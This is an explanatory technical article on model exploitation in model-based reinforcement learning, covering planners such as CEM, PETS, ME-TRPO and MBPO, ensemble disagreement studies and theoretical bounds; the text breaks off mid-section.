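# Model exploitation when planning over learned dynamics models in reinforcement learning

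## What model exploitation is and why planning causes it

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error to act so that it collects as much reward as possible. In the model-based form, the agent also learns to predict the results of its actions and uses those predictions to plan its behaviour. Model exploitation is a failure of this planning in which the agent chooses behaviour that scores well only because the predictions are wrong, and so collects less reward in the real environment than predicted. In bad cases, extra planning makes the real result worse.

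Researchers accept the risk because real experience is hard to collect. Robots are slow and wear out, while a learned model can produce simulated experience as fast as a computer can run it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a book-length introduction to the field, treats this as the central tension of model-based methods, which need less real experience but may lead the agent to learn behaviour that works only in simulation.

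### States, actions, rewards and values

A state is a description of the situation at one moment, such as the angles and speeds of a robot's joints. The agent takes an action, the environment moves to a new state, and the agent receives a number called the reward. The environment's dynamics are the rule that links a state and an action to the next state. Often the agent has to infer the state from camera images or other sensor readings, as Ibarz, Tan and colleagues (2020) explain in *How to Train Your Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning*. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state.

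The agent aims for a high return, the total reward over time. Most work discounts later rewards, making the return r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% as much as an immediate one. Researchers call 1/(1−γ), here 100 steps, the effective horizon, which is roughly how far ahead rewards matter to the agent.

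A value function gives the return to expect from a given starting point under a given policy. For a state s and action a it satisfies

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ · E[Q(s′, a′)],

where R is the reward, s′ the next state, a′ the policy's action there, and E an average over what might happen. In words: the value now is the reward now plus the discounted value of wherever the agent lands. A planner that can only afford to look 20 steps ahead can put a value estimate at the end of those 20 steps to stand in for everything later. If the agent has learned that estimate too, it is one more thing that can be wrong.

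A learned model, also called a dynamics model or world model, is a network trained on recorded experience to predict what follows an action. *Model-Ensemble Trust-Region Policy Optimization* (Kurutach, Clavera and colleagues, 2018) uses a typical recipe. The agent stores every transition it experiences, and the network learns to predict the change in state from the current state and action by minimising the average squared error over the stored transitions. Model-free methods learn a policy or value function directly from the real transitions, without a model.

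The predicted return of a plan or policy is its return under the learned model, and its true return is its return in the real environment.

### Two ways to use a learned model

One way is to plan at the moment of decision. A common combination is model predictive control (MPC) with the cross-entropy method (CEM). With illustrative numbers, it goes like this:

1. For each of the next 20 actions, set up a bell curve with some mean and spread.
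2. Draw 500 action sequences from these curves.
3. Run every sequence through the learned model from the current state and add up the predicted rewards. Each simulated run is a rollout.
4. Keep the 50 sequences with the highest predicted return, and refit the means and spreads to those 50.
5. Go back to step 2, for five rounds in all.
6. Execute only the first action of the resulting plan. Observe the state that really follows, and plan again from there.

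Steps 1 to 5 are CEM, and step 6 makes the procedure MPC. Replanning offers some protection because the agent acts on each forecast for only one step before making a new one. AIhub's *Model-based reinforcement learning theory and practice* (2020) notes that receding-horizon control can make up for small errors in the model. But the procedure still uses the same learned model to score 2,500 candidate plans for every action, or 2.5 million over an episode of 1,000 steps.

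Ibarz and colleagues describe robots that plan with a learned model. The robots handled objects in a bin without supervision, and a network learned from the footage to predict future video frames for a given series of actions. A person then supplied a picture of the goal, and the robot searched for actions whose predicted video ended close to that picture. The robots put an apple on a plate and folded a pair of shorts. Ibarz and colleagues say one limitation of the method is that the planner can exploit inaccuracies in the model and the reward function, which made performance inconsistent.

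The other way is to train a policy on simulated experience, an idea that goes back at least to Richard Sutton's Dyna architecture of 1990. Kurutach and colleagues describe the basic version as a loop. The agent collects real data with its current policy and fits the model to all the data collected so far. It then trains the policy on rollouts in the model until the predicted return stops improving, and goes back to collect more real data. Most of the computation happens before the agent acts, and the resulting policy can respond immediately. Each update moves the policy towards behaviour for which the model predicts high return, so thousands of updates amount to an extensive search, even though the agent never ranks an explicit list of candidates.

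### Prediction error, compounding error and exploitation

Prediction error is the difference between the next state or reward that a model predicts and the one that occurs. Every learned model has some, and more where data is sparse. Deisenroth and Rasmussen (2011) point out in *PILCO*, a paper on learning control from very few trials, that when a model outputs only a single best guess, those guesses become essentially arbitrary once a long prediction leaves the region of the training data. The output doesn't mark them as less reliable than the others.

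Compounding error happens when a model's output becomes its next input. Suppose a model misplaces a robot by 1 centimetre at every step. If the dynamics carry old errors along unchanged, the robot's predicted position is at most 50 centimetres off after 50 steps. If they magnify any displacement by 10% a step, as an unbalanced pole might, the error can exceed 11 metres. If they shrink displacements by 10% a step, it never exceeds 10 centimetres. The size of the error therefore depends on the environment as well as the model. Christopher Atkeson ran into growing errors with a robot arm in the 1990s and reports in *Nonparametric Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* that running an inaccurate learned model forward in time often "blows up".

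*When to Trust Your Model* (Janner, Fu and colleagues, 2019) bounds how far the true return can fall below the predicted return when the agent relies on full-length rollouts. One term in the bound grows with the square of the effective horizon, a factor of 10,000 for γ = 0.99. Janner, Fu and colleagues consider the bound too pessimistic to guide practice, but it helps explain the concern about long rollouts.

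Model exploitation occurs when an optimiser selects a policy because the learned model overrates it. The predicted return of a single fixed policy may be badly wrong, but the error could go in either direction. When an optimiser compares thousands of policies and keeps the one with the highest predicted return, overrated policies are more likely to be selected and underrated ones are discarded. Selecting by predicted return can't separate good policies from overrated ones, since both score highly.

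This is why the usual remedies for overfitting do not solve the problem. Testing a model on held-out data shows whether it predicts well in situations like those in its training data, but Kurutach and colleagues stress that policy optimisation then steers towards situations where data is scarce. They also tried stopping the optimisation early, by checking the policy from held-out starting states, but found this insufficient because the same learned model evaluates the policy and repeats its own mistakes. In their appendix's experiments on Swimmer, a simulated swimming robot, the policy trained with a single learned model had a rising predicted return but a falling true return by the end of each round of training.

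### Why picking the best of many plans inflates the forecast

A numerical example shows how much selection alone can inflate the predicted return of the chosen plan. A planner has 1,000 candidate plans whose true returns have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The model's score for each plan is its true return plus a separate error, which is unrelated to the plan's quality and has a standard deviation of 2. The example has no time steps, so errors cannot compound.

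If the plans' true returns have a standard deviation of 1 and the model's independent errors have a standard deviation of 2, the scores have a standard deviation of √(1² + 2²), about 2.24. The highest of 1,000 draws from a normal distribution is on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, so the winning plan scores about 7.2 above average. Real differences between plans account for only a fifth of the variance in scores, so on average only a fifth of the winner's lead is real. Its true return is about 1.4 above average. The other 5.8 is model error, because choosing the highest score favors plans that the model overestimates.

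That forecast is terrible, but the choice is still decent. The agent does 1.4 better than it would by picking at random, and it would do 1.6 better with 5,000 candidates. As long as the errors are unrelated to which plans are bad, more search keeps helping a little on average, even as the forecast becomes more inflated. A large gap between predicted and true return therefore shows that the prediction is unreliable, but does not by itself show that planning did any harm.

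Harm also requires plans that are truly bad but that the model scores above all others. Suppose one plan in 1,000 is such a trap, with a true return of −5 and a score higher than any ordinary plan can reach. The planner picks a trap whenever one is among the candidates.

| Candidates searched | Winner's predicted return, no traps | Winner's true return, no traps | Chance of meeting a trap | Average true return with traps |
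|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.4 | 0.7 | 1% | 0.6 |
| 100 | 5.6 | 1.1 | 10% | 0.5 |
| 1,000 | 7.2 | 1.4 | 63% | −2.6 |
| 5,000 | 8.2 | 1.6 | over 99% | −5.0 |

The average true return now peaks at around 30 candidates and then falls as the planner searches more. A planner that evaluates 5,000 candidates is almost certain to find a trap. The figure of −5 is arbitrary, and with a milder trap the peak would come at a larger number of candidates. CEM may be more vulnerable than this table suggests because it resamples around high-scoring candidates, so one trap among the 50 survivors can shift the next round of samples towards it.

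The same trade-off appears in general form in Arumugam, Abel and colleagues (2018), *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*. Let a planner choose, by the learned model, the best policy from some restricted set. Their theorem limits how much worse that policy can truly be than the best policy of all. The limit has two parts:

- the loss from restricting the set, even with a perfect model;
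- twice the largest gap between predicted and true value for any policy in the set.

Enlarging the set can only lower the former and raise the latter. This is a worst-case limit, so it allows for harm but doesn't prove that any occurs. The paper also reports an experiment on small random environments with ten states and two actions, which reproduced a result that Jiang and colleagues had reported in 2015. The agent planned with discount factors below the 0.99 used to evaluate it, which leaves fewer policies that could come out as best. Intermediate discount factors worked best, so an agent with a poor model did better by planning less far ahead than the task called for. The best discount factor rose as the model was trained on more data.

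### The Doom experiment

The best-known demonstration is in *World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018) and its conference version, *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution* (2018). Ha and Schmidhuber trained an agent entirely inside a learned simulator of a scene from the video game Doom, then put it into the real game.

In the scene, monsters across a room shoot fireballs, and the player can move left, move right or stay put. The score is the number of time steps survived, up to 2,100 (about a minute of play). An average score above 750 over 100 games counts as solving the task.

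Ha and Schmidhuber first recorded 10,000 games played at random. They trained one network to compress each video frame into 64 numbers. They trained a second, which has a memory of earlier steps, to predict the next 64 numbers and whether the player was about to die, given the current numbers and the action. The second network could then replace the game, since it could generate compressed frames indefinitely and end the episode when the predicted chance of death exceeded 50%. The policy had only 1,088 parameters, compared with more than six million in the two networks. An evolutionary algorithm trained it entirely in the simulated game, testing 64 variants per generation in 16 games each and breeding from those that survived longest.

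In early experiments, the agent found a way of moving that kept the monsters from ever firing in some simulated games. When a fireball did begin to form, the agent moved in a way that put it out. *AI Finds A Way* (2026), which retells the case, notes that nothing like this is possible in Doom. Ha and Schmidhuber call it cheating and give two reasons for it. First, the simulator was only approximate and could not keep the number of monsters right. Second, the policy's inputs included the second network's internal memory, which they compare to giving a player access to the internal state of the game engine. The policy could learn which movements put that memory into a state where fireballs disappeared.

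Their countermeasure was to add randomness. The second network does not output a single prediction. It outputs a mixture of five bell curves for each number, and the simulator draws the next frame from the mixture. Separate curves can stand for separate events, such as a monster firing or holding back. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. Near zero, the simulator is almost deterministic; above 1, unlikely events turn up more often than the network learned to expect. Ha and Schmidhuber trained agents at five temperatures and tested them over 100 real games:

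| Temperature | Score in the simulator | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 |
| 0.50 | 2060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 |
| 1.00 | 1145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 |
| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1092 ± 556 |
| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 |
| Random policy | – | 210 ± 108 |
| Best earlier leaderboard entry | – | 820 ± 58 |

The simulated and real scores move in nearly opposite directions as the temperature rises. At the lowest temperature, the agent survived almost to the limit in simulation but did no better than random play in the real game. At 1.15, it scored less than half as much in simulation but comfortably solved the real task.

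The temperature 0.1 row is the most dramatic, but it is probably not the clearest case of exploitation. At that temperature the simulator got stuck on the outcome in which monsters do not fire, and Ha and Schmidhuber say it stayed there whatever the agent did. Any policy would have earned a near-perfect score, so the optimiser did not need to find an error. The trick of extinguishing fireballs fits the definition better, since the search selected particular movements because the model overrated them.

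Randomness helped with both problems by bringing the fireballs back and making tricks harder to rely on. The tricks probably became less reliable because a sequence of movements can steer the network's memory into a safe state only if each step follows predictably from the last, and random draws break that predictability, though the experiment did not isolate this mechanism. Randomness also made the simulated game harder than the real one, with fireballs on erratic paths and occasional deaths for no visible reason, so a policy that coped with it had some margin for error in the real game.

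The remedy has limits. At a temperature of 1.30, the simulated game became too hard and the real score dropped by about a third, although play was more consistent. Only the right-hand column shows which temperature is best, so finding it took tests in the real game. The remedy also adds noise everywhere, including where the model was already accurate. The individual numbers deserve some caution because the spreads are wide and the paper describes training a single agent at each setting.

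Exploitation was also easy because all the data came from random play before training began. The agent never tried its trick in the real game, so its failure there could not be used to correct the model. Ha and Schmidhuber say that one round of data collection and training was enough here only because the task was simple. For harder tasks, they propose that the agent repeatedly return to the real environment, record what happens and retrain the model.

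### Where the term comes from

Model exploitation is older than deep learning. In 1996, Jeff Schneider tested planners on moving a simulated cart to a target as fast as possible without dropping the pole balanced on it. A planner that treated its learned model as correct succeeded from 12 units away but failed from any farther. Schneider's *Exploiting Model Uncertainty Estimates for Safe Dynamic Control Learning* explains that the best path under the model strayed far from the 50 recorded points the model was learned from. A planner that averaged over the model's uncertainty started from 17 units away and never dropped the pole.

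A year later Atkeson wrote that "the planning process seeks out modeling error that reduces apparent cost". The task was to get a robot arm to swing a pendulum upright, and Atkeson let plans depart from the learned model's predictions but penalized each departure. Learning failed when the penalty was zero, because the model then had no influence, and planning failed when the penalty was so high that plans had to follow the model strictly. A wide range of penalties in between worked, and the robot swung the pendulum upright on its third trial.

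Deisenroth and Rasmussen used the term "model bias" for the built-in assumption that the learned model resembles reality closely enough. The term attributes the problem to trust in the model and leaves out the optimiser's role. Their method tracked the range of dynamics that would fit the data and carried that uncertainty through its long-term predictions. It learned to swing up and balance a real pendulum from 17.5 seconds of experience.

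In 2018, several papers put more emphasis on how planning exploits a model's errors. Arumugam and colleagues called the problem "planner overfitting". Ha and Schmidhuber described "adversarial" policies and a trade-off between realism and exploitability. Kurutach and colleagues kept the older name but described policies that exploit regions with too little data, and they addressed the problem with an ensemble of models trained on the same task. Janner and colleagues used the exact phrase "model exploitation" in 2019. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) credits the term to Janner and colleagues and to Ha and Schmidhuber, and defines it formally: a model is exploitable if it ranks some pair of policies in the opposite order from the real environment.

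## PETS and planning with an ensemble of models

A planner that uses a single learned model has nothing to check a high score against. An ensemble offers a partial check, because several models trained on the same task make similar predictions where data is plentiful, but their predictions tend to vary where it is scarce. The best-known planner built on this idea is PETS (probabilistic ensembles with trajectory sampling), introduced in *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models* (Chua, Calandra and colleagues, 2018) and designed to represent two kinds of uncertainty.

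Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the environment, like the roll of a die, and more data does not remove it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of data. A robot that has never stepped on ice can't predict how it will slide, but it could learn to. Epistemic uncertainty matters more for model exploitation because it is high where the model has little training data.

### How PETS chooses an action

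Each network in PETS takes a state and an action and outputs a bell curve for every number that describes the next state. For one such number, with predicted mean μ, predicted variance σ² and actual outcome y, the training loss is

(μ − y)²/σ² + log σ².

The first term penalizes an error more when the predicted variance is small. The second keeps the network from predicting a huge variance everywhere. If the errors in some region have a typical size of 2, the loss is lowest at σ = 2, so the predicted variance comes to match the scatter in the data. This is how PETS represents aleatoric uncertainty.

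The variance is a poor measure of epistemic uncertainty, because nothing in the loss controls it away from the training data. Chua and colleagues saw it collapse towards zero or explode there, so they limited it to its range on the training data. They represented epistemic uncertainty by the disagreement among five networks, each trained on its own bootstrap sample. A bootstrap sample has as many transitions as the dataset, drawn from it with replacement, so it contains about 63% of the distinct transitions, some of them several times.

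To choose an action, PETS runs CEM inside MPC and scores each candidate plan as follows:

1. Make 20 copies of the current state, called particles, and assign each one to a network.
2. At every step of the plan, let each particle's network output its bell curves, and move the particle to a random draw from them.
3. Add up each particle's rewards and average the totals over all 20 particles.

For each action, PETS evaluates 2,500 candidate plans with 20 rollouts each, for a total of 50,000 rollouts. After each trial, it adds the new experience to its data and retrains the networks.

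The second step has two variants. In TS1, each particle switches to a randomly chosen network at every time step. In TS∞, it keeps the same network throughout, on the grounds that the true dynamics do not change over time. TS∞ also allows aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty to be measured separately, the first as the spread among particles that share a network and the second as the spread between the networks' averages. PETS does not use this separation when it scores plans, but Chua and colleagues suggest using it to guide exploration.

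### Half-cheetah and the ablations

Half-cheetah is a simulated two-legged runner with six motors, rewarded for forward speed. On this task, PETS matched the performance of two model-free methods, using 8 times fewer samples than Soft Actor-Critic and 125 times fewer than Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO). PETS reached PPO's final performance in under 100 trials on all four tasks that Chua and colleagues tried.

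The learning curves in the PETS paper show the highest reward so far in each run, averaged over ten runs. Such a curve can never fall, so it would hide any drop in reward caused by the planner exploiting a model error. In *Regularizing Trajectory Optimization with Denoising Autoencoders*, Boney, Di Palo and colleagues (2019) plotted average returns instead. They warned that this may make PETS look worse, although their version of PETS matched the original when measured by highest reward so far.

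Chua and colleagues also compared four types of model:

| Model | Aleatoric uncertainty | Epistemic uncertainty | Overall rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of probabilistic networks | Yes | Yes | 1 |
| Single probabilistic network | Yes | No | 2 |
| Ensemble of deterministic networks | No | Yes | 3 |
| Single deterministic network | No | No | 4 |

The way particles move through the ensemble mattered much less. Even replacing the particles with the ensemble's average prediction, fed back in at each step, lowered performance only slightly.

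The ranking is odd if the variance is meant to capture randomness, since standard simulated tasks have hardly any. PETS-style networks have a minimum variance, and Lutter, Hasenclever and colleagues (2021) suggest in *Learning Dynamics Models for Model Predictive Agents* that the noise it adds to predictions makes the networks harder to exploit, much as a higher temperature did in the Doom experiment. They also found that deterministic ensembles did at least as well as probabilistic ones once training covered predictions several steps ahead.

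Some of the ensemble's advantage may come from better prediction. Boney and colleagues trained a single network for 100 or more passes over the data after each episode, compared with five in PETS, and it did almost as well as PETS in the early episodes. The ablations therefore don't show how much of PETS's success comes from resisting exploitation.

### What averaging protects against

Suppose five models score two plans. The first plan has a true return of 12, and every model predicts 12. The second has a true return of 0, but one model predicts 30 while the other four predict 0. The second plan's mean score is 6, so a planner that averages the five predictions picks the first plan. A planner using only the mistaken model would pick the second.

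If all five models share the error, the worthless plan has a mean of 30 and wins. It also wins if only three share the error, with a mean of 18, even though the models disagree widely. PETS maximises the average and does not penalise disagreement. Two later methods, MOPO and MOReL, added explicit penalties.

How much averaging helps depends on how far the models' errors are shared. Take again the earlier example of a planner with 1,000 candidate plans:

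| Model used for scoring | Winner's predicted return | Winner's true return |
|---|---|---|
| One model | 7.2 | 1.4 |
| Five models, independent errors | 4.3 | 2.4 |
| Five models, half the error variance shared | 6.0 | 1.8 |
| 100 models, half the error variance shared | 5.6 | 1.9 |

An ensemble of five models removes most of the inflation if their errors are independent. But when the models share half their error variance, growing the ensemble from five to 100 removes almost no more of it. Models in a real ensemble are bound to share some error because they have the same architecture and learn from the same data.

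The evidence on ensemble size is mixed. Lutter and colleagues found only marginal gains beyond five members. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) calls five too few for long rollouts, where errors compound, and uses 100.

Another option is to train the members to differ. Kaur (2025), in *Entropy-Regularized Gradient Estimators for Approximate Bayesian Inference*, reran PETS with five training methods that do this. All five beat the standard ensemble on an object-pushing task. On half-cheetah, one did better and four did worse. Kaur ran each method only twice on these tasks, so the half-cheetah differences may be noise.

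### ME-TRPO: an ensemble for training a policy

ME-TRPO, a method by Kurutach and colleagues, trains a policy on experience simulated by an ensemble. It updates the policy with Trust Region Policy Optimization, which limits how far each update can change the policy. The ensemble's members are deterministic and differ only in their starting weights and the order of their training data. At every simulated step, a randomly chosen member predicts the next state, as in TS1.

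Switching randomly between ensemble members at each step makes it harder for a policy to learn exploits that take several steps. Suppose a policy could exploit one of five members if that member made three predictions in a row. With random switching, the chance that this member makes the next three predictions is 1 in 125 at any given point. If one member predicts the whole episode, the policy can use the exploit in one episode out of five.

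Kurutach and colleagues found that switching randomly between ensemble members during an episode was the most reliable of the options they tried. Using one member for a whole episode allowed the policy to overfit. On half-cheetah, policies trained on the members' mean or median prediction got worse late in training. In PETS, by contrast, the choice of method made little difference. This may be because thousands of policy updates search more thoroughly than a few rounds of CEM, but neither paper tested that explanation.

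ME-TRPO also uses the ensemble to decide when to stop training the policy. After every five updates, it checks the policy under each member separately, and training continues as long as the policy has improved under more than 70% of them. After a short grace period without enough improvement, the agent goes back to collecting real data.

Checking against the real environment instead worked worse. Kurutach and colleagues say it was over-cautious and allowed too little exploration, so the learned model was poorer. An agent that keeps collecting real data can apparently tolerate some model exploitation.

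ME-TRPO matched model-free methods on six simulated tasks with about 100 times less data. Performance improved as the ensemble grew from one model to 5, 10 and 20, most clearly on half-cheetah and a four-legged "ant".

### Exploitation that gets past the ensemble

Lutter and colleagues compared planning with learned models to planning with the true simulator, so any shortfall had to come from the learned model. They trained the models on a fixed set of 500 episodes per task, recorded at several stages of a model-free agent's training. On four of five tasks, planning with the learned models did only slightly worse than planning with the simulator. On the fifth, in which a humanoid has to stand up, every learned model failed, and the planner found actions that the model predicted would leave the body floating in mid-air.

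The clearest case of exploitation came from a task in which the agent swings a ball on a string into a cup. The planner often tried to pass the ball through the bottom of the cup. The models predicted the collision correctly for ordinary action sequences. They failed only when the planner, searching for high reward, found a sequence for which they missed the collision. Across the tasks, planners with a learned model often overestimated their future reward, while the same planners with the true simulator rarely did.

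Ensembles doubled the reward for deterministic models on the ball task. Lutter and colleagues still judged them insufficient, and they propose training the model against the planner so that it learns to correct the errors the planner finds. However, their dataset was fixed. In its normal loop, PETS would have recorded the ball bouncing off the cup and trained on that, so the result only covers ensembles trained without new data.

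Boney and colleagues kept the ensemble the same and changed the optimiser. They trained three PETS models on half-cheetah for 300 episodes, then compared CEM with Adam, an optimiser that calculates how each action affects the predicted return and adjusts all the actions accordingly. They tested both with and without a penalty on unfamiliar plans:

| Planner | Average return on half-cheetah |
|---|---|
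| CEM | 10,955 ± 2,865 |
| CEM with penalty | 12,967 ± 3,216 |
| Adam | Failed completely |
| Adam with penalty | 12,796 ± 2,716 |

Without the penalty, Adam chose actions that drove the simulator into unstable states. The models were good enough for CEM to earn a reward of about 11,000, so the failure came from Adam's more efficient search. In plots of single planning runs, true reward on half-cheetah fell well short of predicted reward, much more so with Adam than with CEM. There was no such gap on cartpole, which has a single action dimension and is easy to model.

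The penalty comes from a denoising autoencoder, a network trained to remove random noise from short stretches of past experience. Given a familiar stretch x, its output g(x) is close to x. Given an unfamiliar one, it makes a large correction towards the data. The planner then maximises

predicted return − α · Σ ‖g(x) − x‖²,

where α sets the strength of the penalty and the sum runs over the stretches in the plan.

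The autoencoder is itself a learned network, so a planner might exploit it too. Boney and colleagues raise this objection and reply, without proof, that the autoencoder learns which direction leads back towards the data, which should leave fewer errors to exploit than an estimate of how probable a plan is. The autoencoder clearly improves planning with Adam, but with CEM the spreads of results with and without it overlap heavily.

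The penalty also discourages exploration. In a separate experiment, agents trained with it from the start learned to run within a few episodes but stopped improving after about ten, and never performed as well as fully trained PETS.

More data does not necessarily solve the problem. Boney and colleagues also trained a single network on about half a million steps from a simulated chemical reactor with only three valves. When they optimized a plan with Adam, it made abrupt valve changes that scored well in the model but broke the pressure limit in the simulator. With the penalty, the plan reached its targets in about ten simulated hours, much faster than the engineers' own controller.

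### Does disagreement track the model's error?

Ensembles can only warn of errors on which their members disagree. Several papers from 2026 measured how often that happens.

Singh (2026), in *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale*, tested a publicly released five-member ensemble model of a four-legged robot. Disagreement among the members ranked the errors well, with a rank correlation of 0.90 over 100 steps (1 would be perfect), but badly understated their size. Even one step ahead, the average error was about eight times the spread among members, when it should have been slightly smaller than the spread. At 100 steps, only 4.6% of true values fell within one standard deviation of the prediction, compared with the expected 68%.

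The ensemble's design was part of the cause. Its members shared 89% of their parameters, and the software fed their average prediction back to all of them, so separate errors could not build up. When Singh let each member continue from its own predictions, as TS∞ does, coverage rose from 4.6% to 33%. Ensembles of fully separate networks came closer but still understated their errors.

Singh trained no policy and used data from ordinary walking, which limits what the high rank correlation can show about exploitation. Even when the rank correlation is high, a single plan with a large error and little disagreement among the models may be enough to mislead a planner.

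Ensemble disagreement is a less reliable sign of error in models that predict a latent state, an internal code for the situation that is usually computed from camera images. *Biased Dreams* (Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) studied the type of latent-state model used in Dreamer, a widely used family of agents. When rollouts started in unfamiliar situations, the predictions drifted back towards familiar latent states, and disagreement shrank even though the rollout no longer matched the real environment. If the familiar states also had high rewards, the model overestimated the return. When an ensemble predicted joint angles and speeds instead, unfamiliar rollouts became unstable and disagreement rose, so the error was at least visible.

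*The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (2026) examined five predictors that shared one image encoder. Disagreement among the predictors had a rank correlation of 0.68 with prediction error when actions came from a policy trained for the task. Under random actions, the correlation was 0.03, too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Optimisers tend to move outside the training data, so disagreement may be least informative where it matters most for planning.

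Khan and Šiljak (2026), in *Nothing to Disagree About*, used three versions of DINO-WM, a model that predicts the output of a fixed, pretrained image encoder. They measured physical error as the distance between the predicted and actual position of a block that a simulated robot pushes. The rank correlation between the three versions' disagreement and this error was 0.56 one step ahead, but only 0.22 by step 15 of a rollout.

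When the floor was made slippery, physical error rose to 2.8 times its normal level, but disagreement among the models fell to 0.77 times its normal level. A change in lighting, which did not affect the physics, raised disagreement by 13%.

Khan and Šiljak attribute this to the models all making little use of motion. The models receive three recent frames, but removing all signs of motion from those frames barely changed their predictions. On the original training floor, the block moved only when pushed, so the latest frame and the action were nearly enough to predict what came next. On the slippery floor, the block's motion is the evidence that something has changed, but none of the models use it. The three models were trained for only about 5% as many steps as the original model, but the fully trained original also made little use of motion. Khan and Šiljak therefore expect that a more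 varied ensemble would not help, and propose predictors that take account of how objects respond to being pushed.

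## MBPO and short rollouts from real states

An ensemble cannot reveal errors that all its members share. Another way to limit the damage from model errors is to use the model only for short predictions, so that errors have little time to grow. MBPO (model-based policy optimization), which Janner and colleagues proposed in 2019, uses short rollouts that each start from a state the agent has visited in the real environment.

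### How MBPO works

Like ME-TRPO, MBPO trains a policy on simulated experience. It stores real transitions in a replay buffer and simulated ones in a second buffer, and runs this loop:

1. Train an ensemble of seven probabilistic networks, of the same kind as in PETS, on the real transitions. The networks predict the reward as well as the next state.
2. Take one action in the real environment and add the transition to the replay buffer.
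3. Draw 400 states at random from the replay buffer.
4. From each of these states, simulate k steps. At every step the current policy chooses the action, and a randomly chosen network predicts what follows.
5. Update the policy 20 to 40 times on the simulated transitions, then return to step 2. After every 1,000 real steps, return to step 1 instead.

The updates in step 5 use the model-free method Soft Actor-Critic (SAC). SAC trains a critic network to estimate Q(s, a) and shifts the policy towards actions with high estimates, plus a bonus for randomness in the policy. A critic update needs only one transition, because it moves Q(s, a) towards r + γQ(s′, a′), which uses the critic's own estimate at s′ in place of the rewards that come later.

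Branching separates the model's horizon from the task's. An episode of Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, lasts up to 1,000 steps. If rollouts start at the beginning of the episode, as in ME-TRPO, the model has to get 699 predictions roughly right before its prediction for step 700 is useful. Janner and colleagues point out that earlier work tested such methods on shortened tasks for this reason. MBPO can start from a real state at step 700 and predict only step 701. Prediction errors compound over at most k steps, while the critic still estimates returns over the full task.

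Short rollouts give only partial protection, because the critic accumulates reward errors over more steps than the rollout contains. Suppose the model predicts every reward 0.01 too low. With γ = 0.99, the critic's values converge to 1 too low, even if every rollout lasts a single step.

### Three bounds on the true return

Janner and colleagues prove three lower limits on the true return. Each subtracts a penalty from a return computed with the model, and the penalty depends on two quantities:

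- ε, the model error, is the distance between the predicted and real distributions of what follows an action. It is an average over the states that the data-collecting policy visits, taken at the worst time step.
- δ, the policy shift, is the distance between the action probabilities of the current policy and those of the data-collecting policy, in the worst state.

Both are total variation distances, which run from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. Theorem 4.1 covers full-length rollouts. If r_max is the largest possible reward, then

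true return ≥ predicted return − 2γ·r_max·(ε + 2δ)/(1−γ)² − 4·r_max·δ/(1−γ).

The first penalty grows with the square of the horizon because simulated states drift further from the real ones at every step, and each step's drift affects the reward. The second accounts for the two policies choosing different actions even in the same state. An update that raises the predicted return by more than the total penalty is guaranteed to raise the true return.

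Theorem 4.2 covers branched rollouts. Its predicted return belongs to a hybrid run, in which the old policy acts in the real environment up to the branching point and the new policy then acts in the model for k steps. With like terms combined, the penalty is

2·r_max·[γᵏδ/(1−γ)² + 2δ/(1−γ) + k(ε + 2δ)/(1−γ)].

The first term is the penalty for starting from states that the old policy reached. It shrinks as k grows, because the new policy has more time to reach states of its own. The second is a fixed penalty for the change in actions after the branch. The third is the penalty for relying on the model for k steps.

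Theorem 4.3 assumes that the model's error under the current policy, ε′, is known. The penalty becomes

2·r_max·[γᵏδ/(1−γ)² + kε′/(1−γ)].

Lengthening the rollout from k to k + 1 steps lowers the first term by γᵏδ/(1−γ) and raises the second by ε′/(1−γ). The extra step therefore pays only while

γᵏδ > ε′.

With a discount factor of 0.99 and a policy shift of 0.1, the best rollout lengths are:

| Model error under the current policy | Best k |
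|---|---|
| 0.10 or more | 0 |
| 0.09 | 11 |
| 0.05 | 69 |
| 0.01 | 230 |

A model is worth using only if its error is smaller than the shift in the policy since the agent collected its data. If the policy has barely changed, the real transitions already show what it will encounter, and simulated ones mostly add errors.

Theorem 4.2 always gives k = 0 because it uses ε + 2δ in place of ε′, so an extra step removes at most δ from the penalty and adds at least 2δ. The 2δ comes from a worst-case assumption about how quickly the model's error grows as the policy moves away from the data. Janner and colleagues instead measured this growth by training models on one policy's data and testing them on later policies. The error rose with the policy shift, but more slowly when the model had more training data. Theorem 4.3 can give k > 0 only if the error rises by less than one unit per unit of policy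 shift.

The guarantee is far too weak to use. In the example with a model error of 0.09, the penalty is 2,000·r_max at k = 0 and about 1,989·r_max at k = 11, but two returns can differ by at most 200·r_max if rewards lie between −r_max and r_max. One NeurIPS reviewer of the paper by Janner and colleagues asked how tight the first bound was, and another thought the theory led to limited conclusions for the space it took up.

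*A Contraction Approach to Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Fan and Ramadge, 2020) raises a more basic problem. The bounds apply to environments with random transitions, but the simulator in the MBPO experiments is deterministic. If only one next state is possible, a model that misses it even slightly has no overlap with the truth, so its total variation distance is 1, the same as for a model that is far off. The formula would then give k = 0 for any real network.

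Fan and Ramadge also object that the bound favours long rollouts when the model is nearly perfect, although errors accumulate with length. This objection is less convincing, since a perfect model has no errors to accumulate. Their analysis also covers deterministic transitions and always favours short branches. At most, the MBPO bounds explain why an intermediate length might be best, and the length itself has to be found experimentally.

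### How long should the rollouts be?

On the four-legged Ant, MBPO performed as well after 300,000 real steps as SAC did after 3 million. Janner and colleagues report that PETS struggled on tasks of this size. On Hopper, MBPO needed the equivalent of 14 minutes of real-time experience. MBPO's final performance was similar to that of the best model-free methods, which earlier model-based methods had often failed to match.

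Most of this speed came from the simulated data, not from updating the policy more often. Janner and colleagues tested this by running SAC without a model but with as many updates per real step as MBPO, and it learned only slightly faster than usual.

They also varied the rollout length on Hopper:

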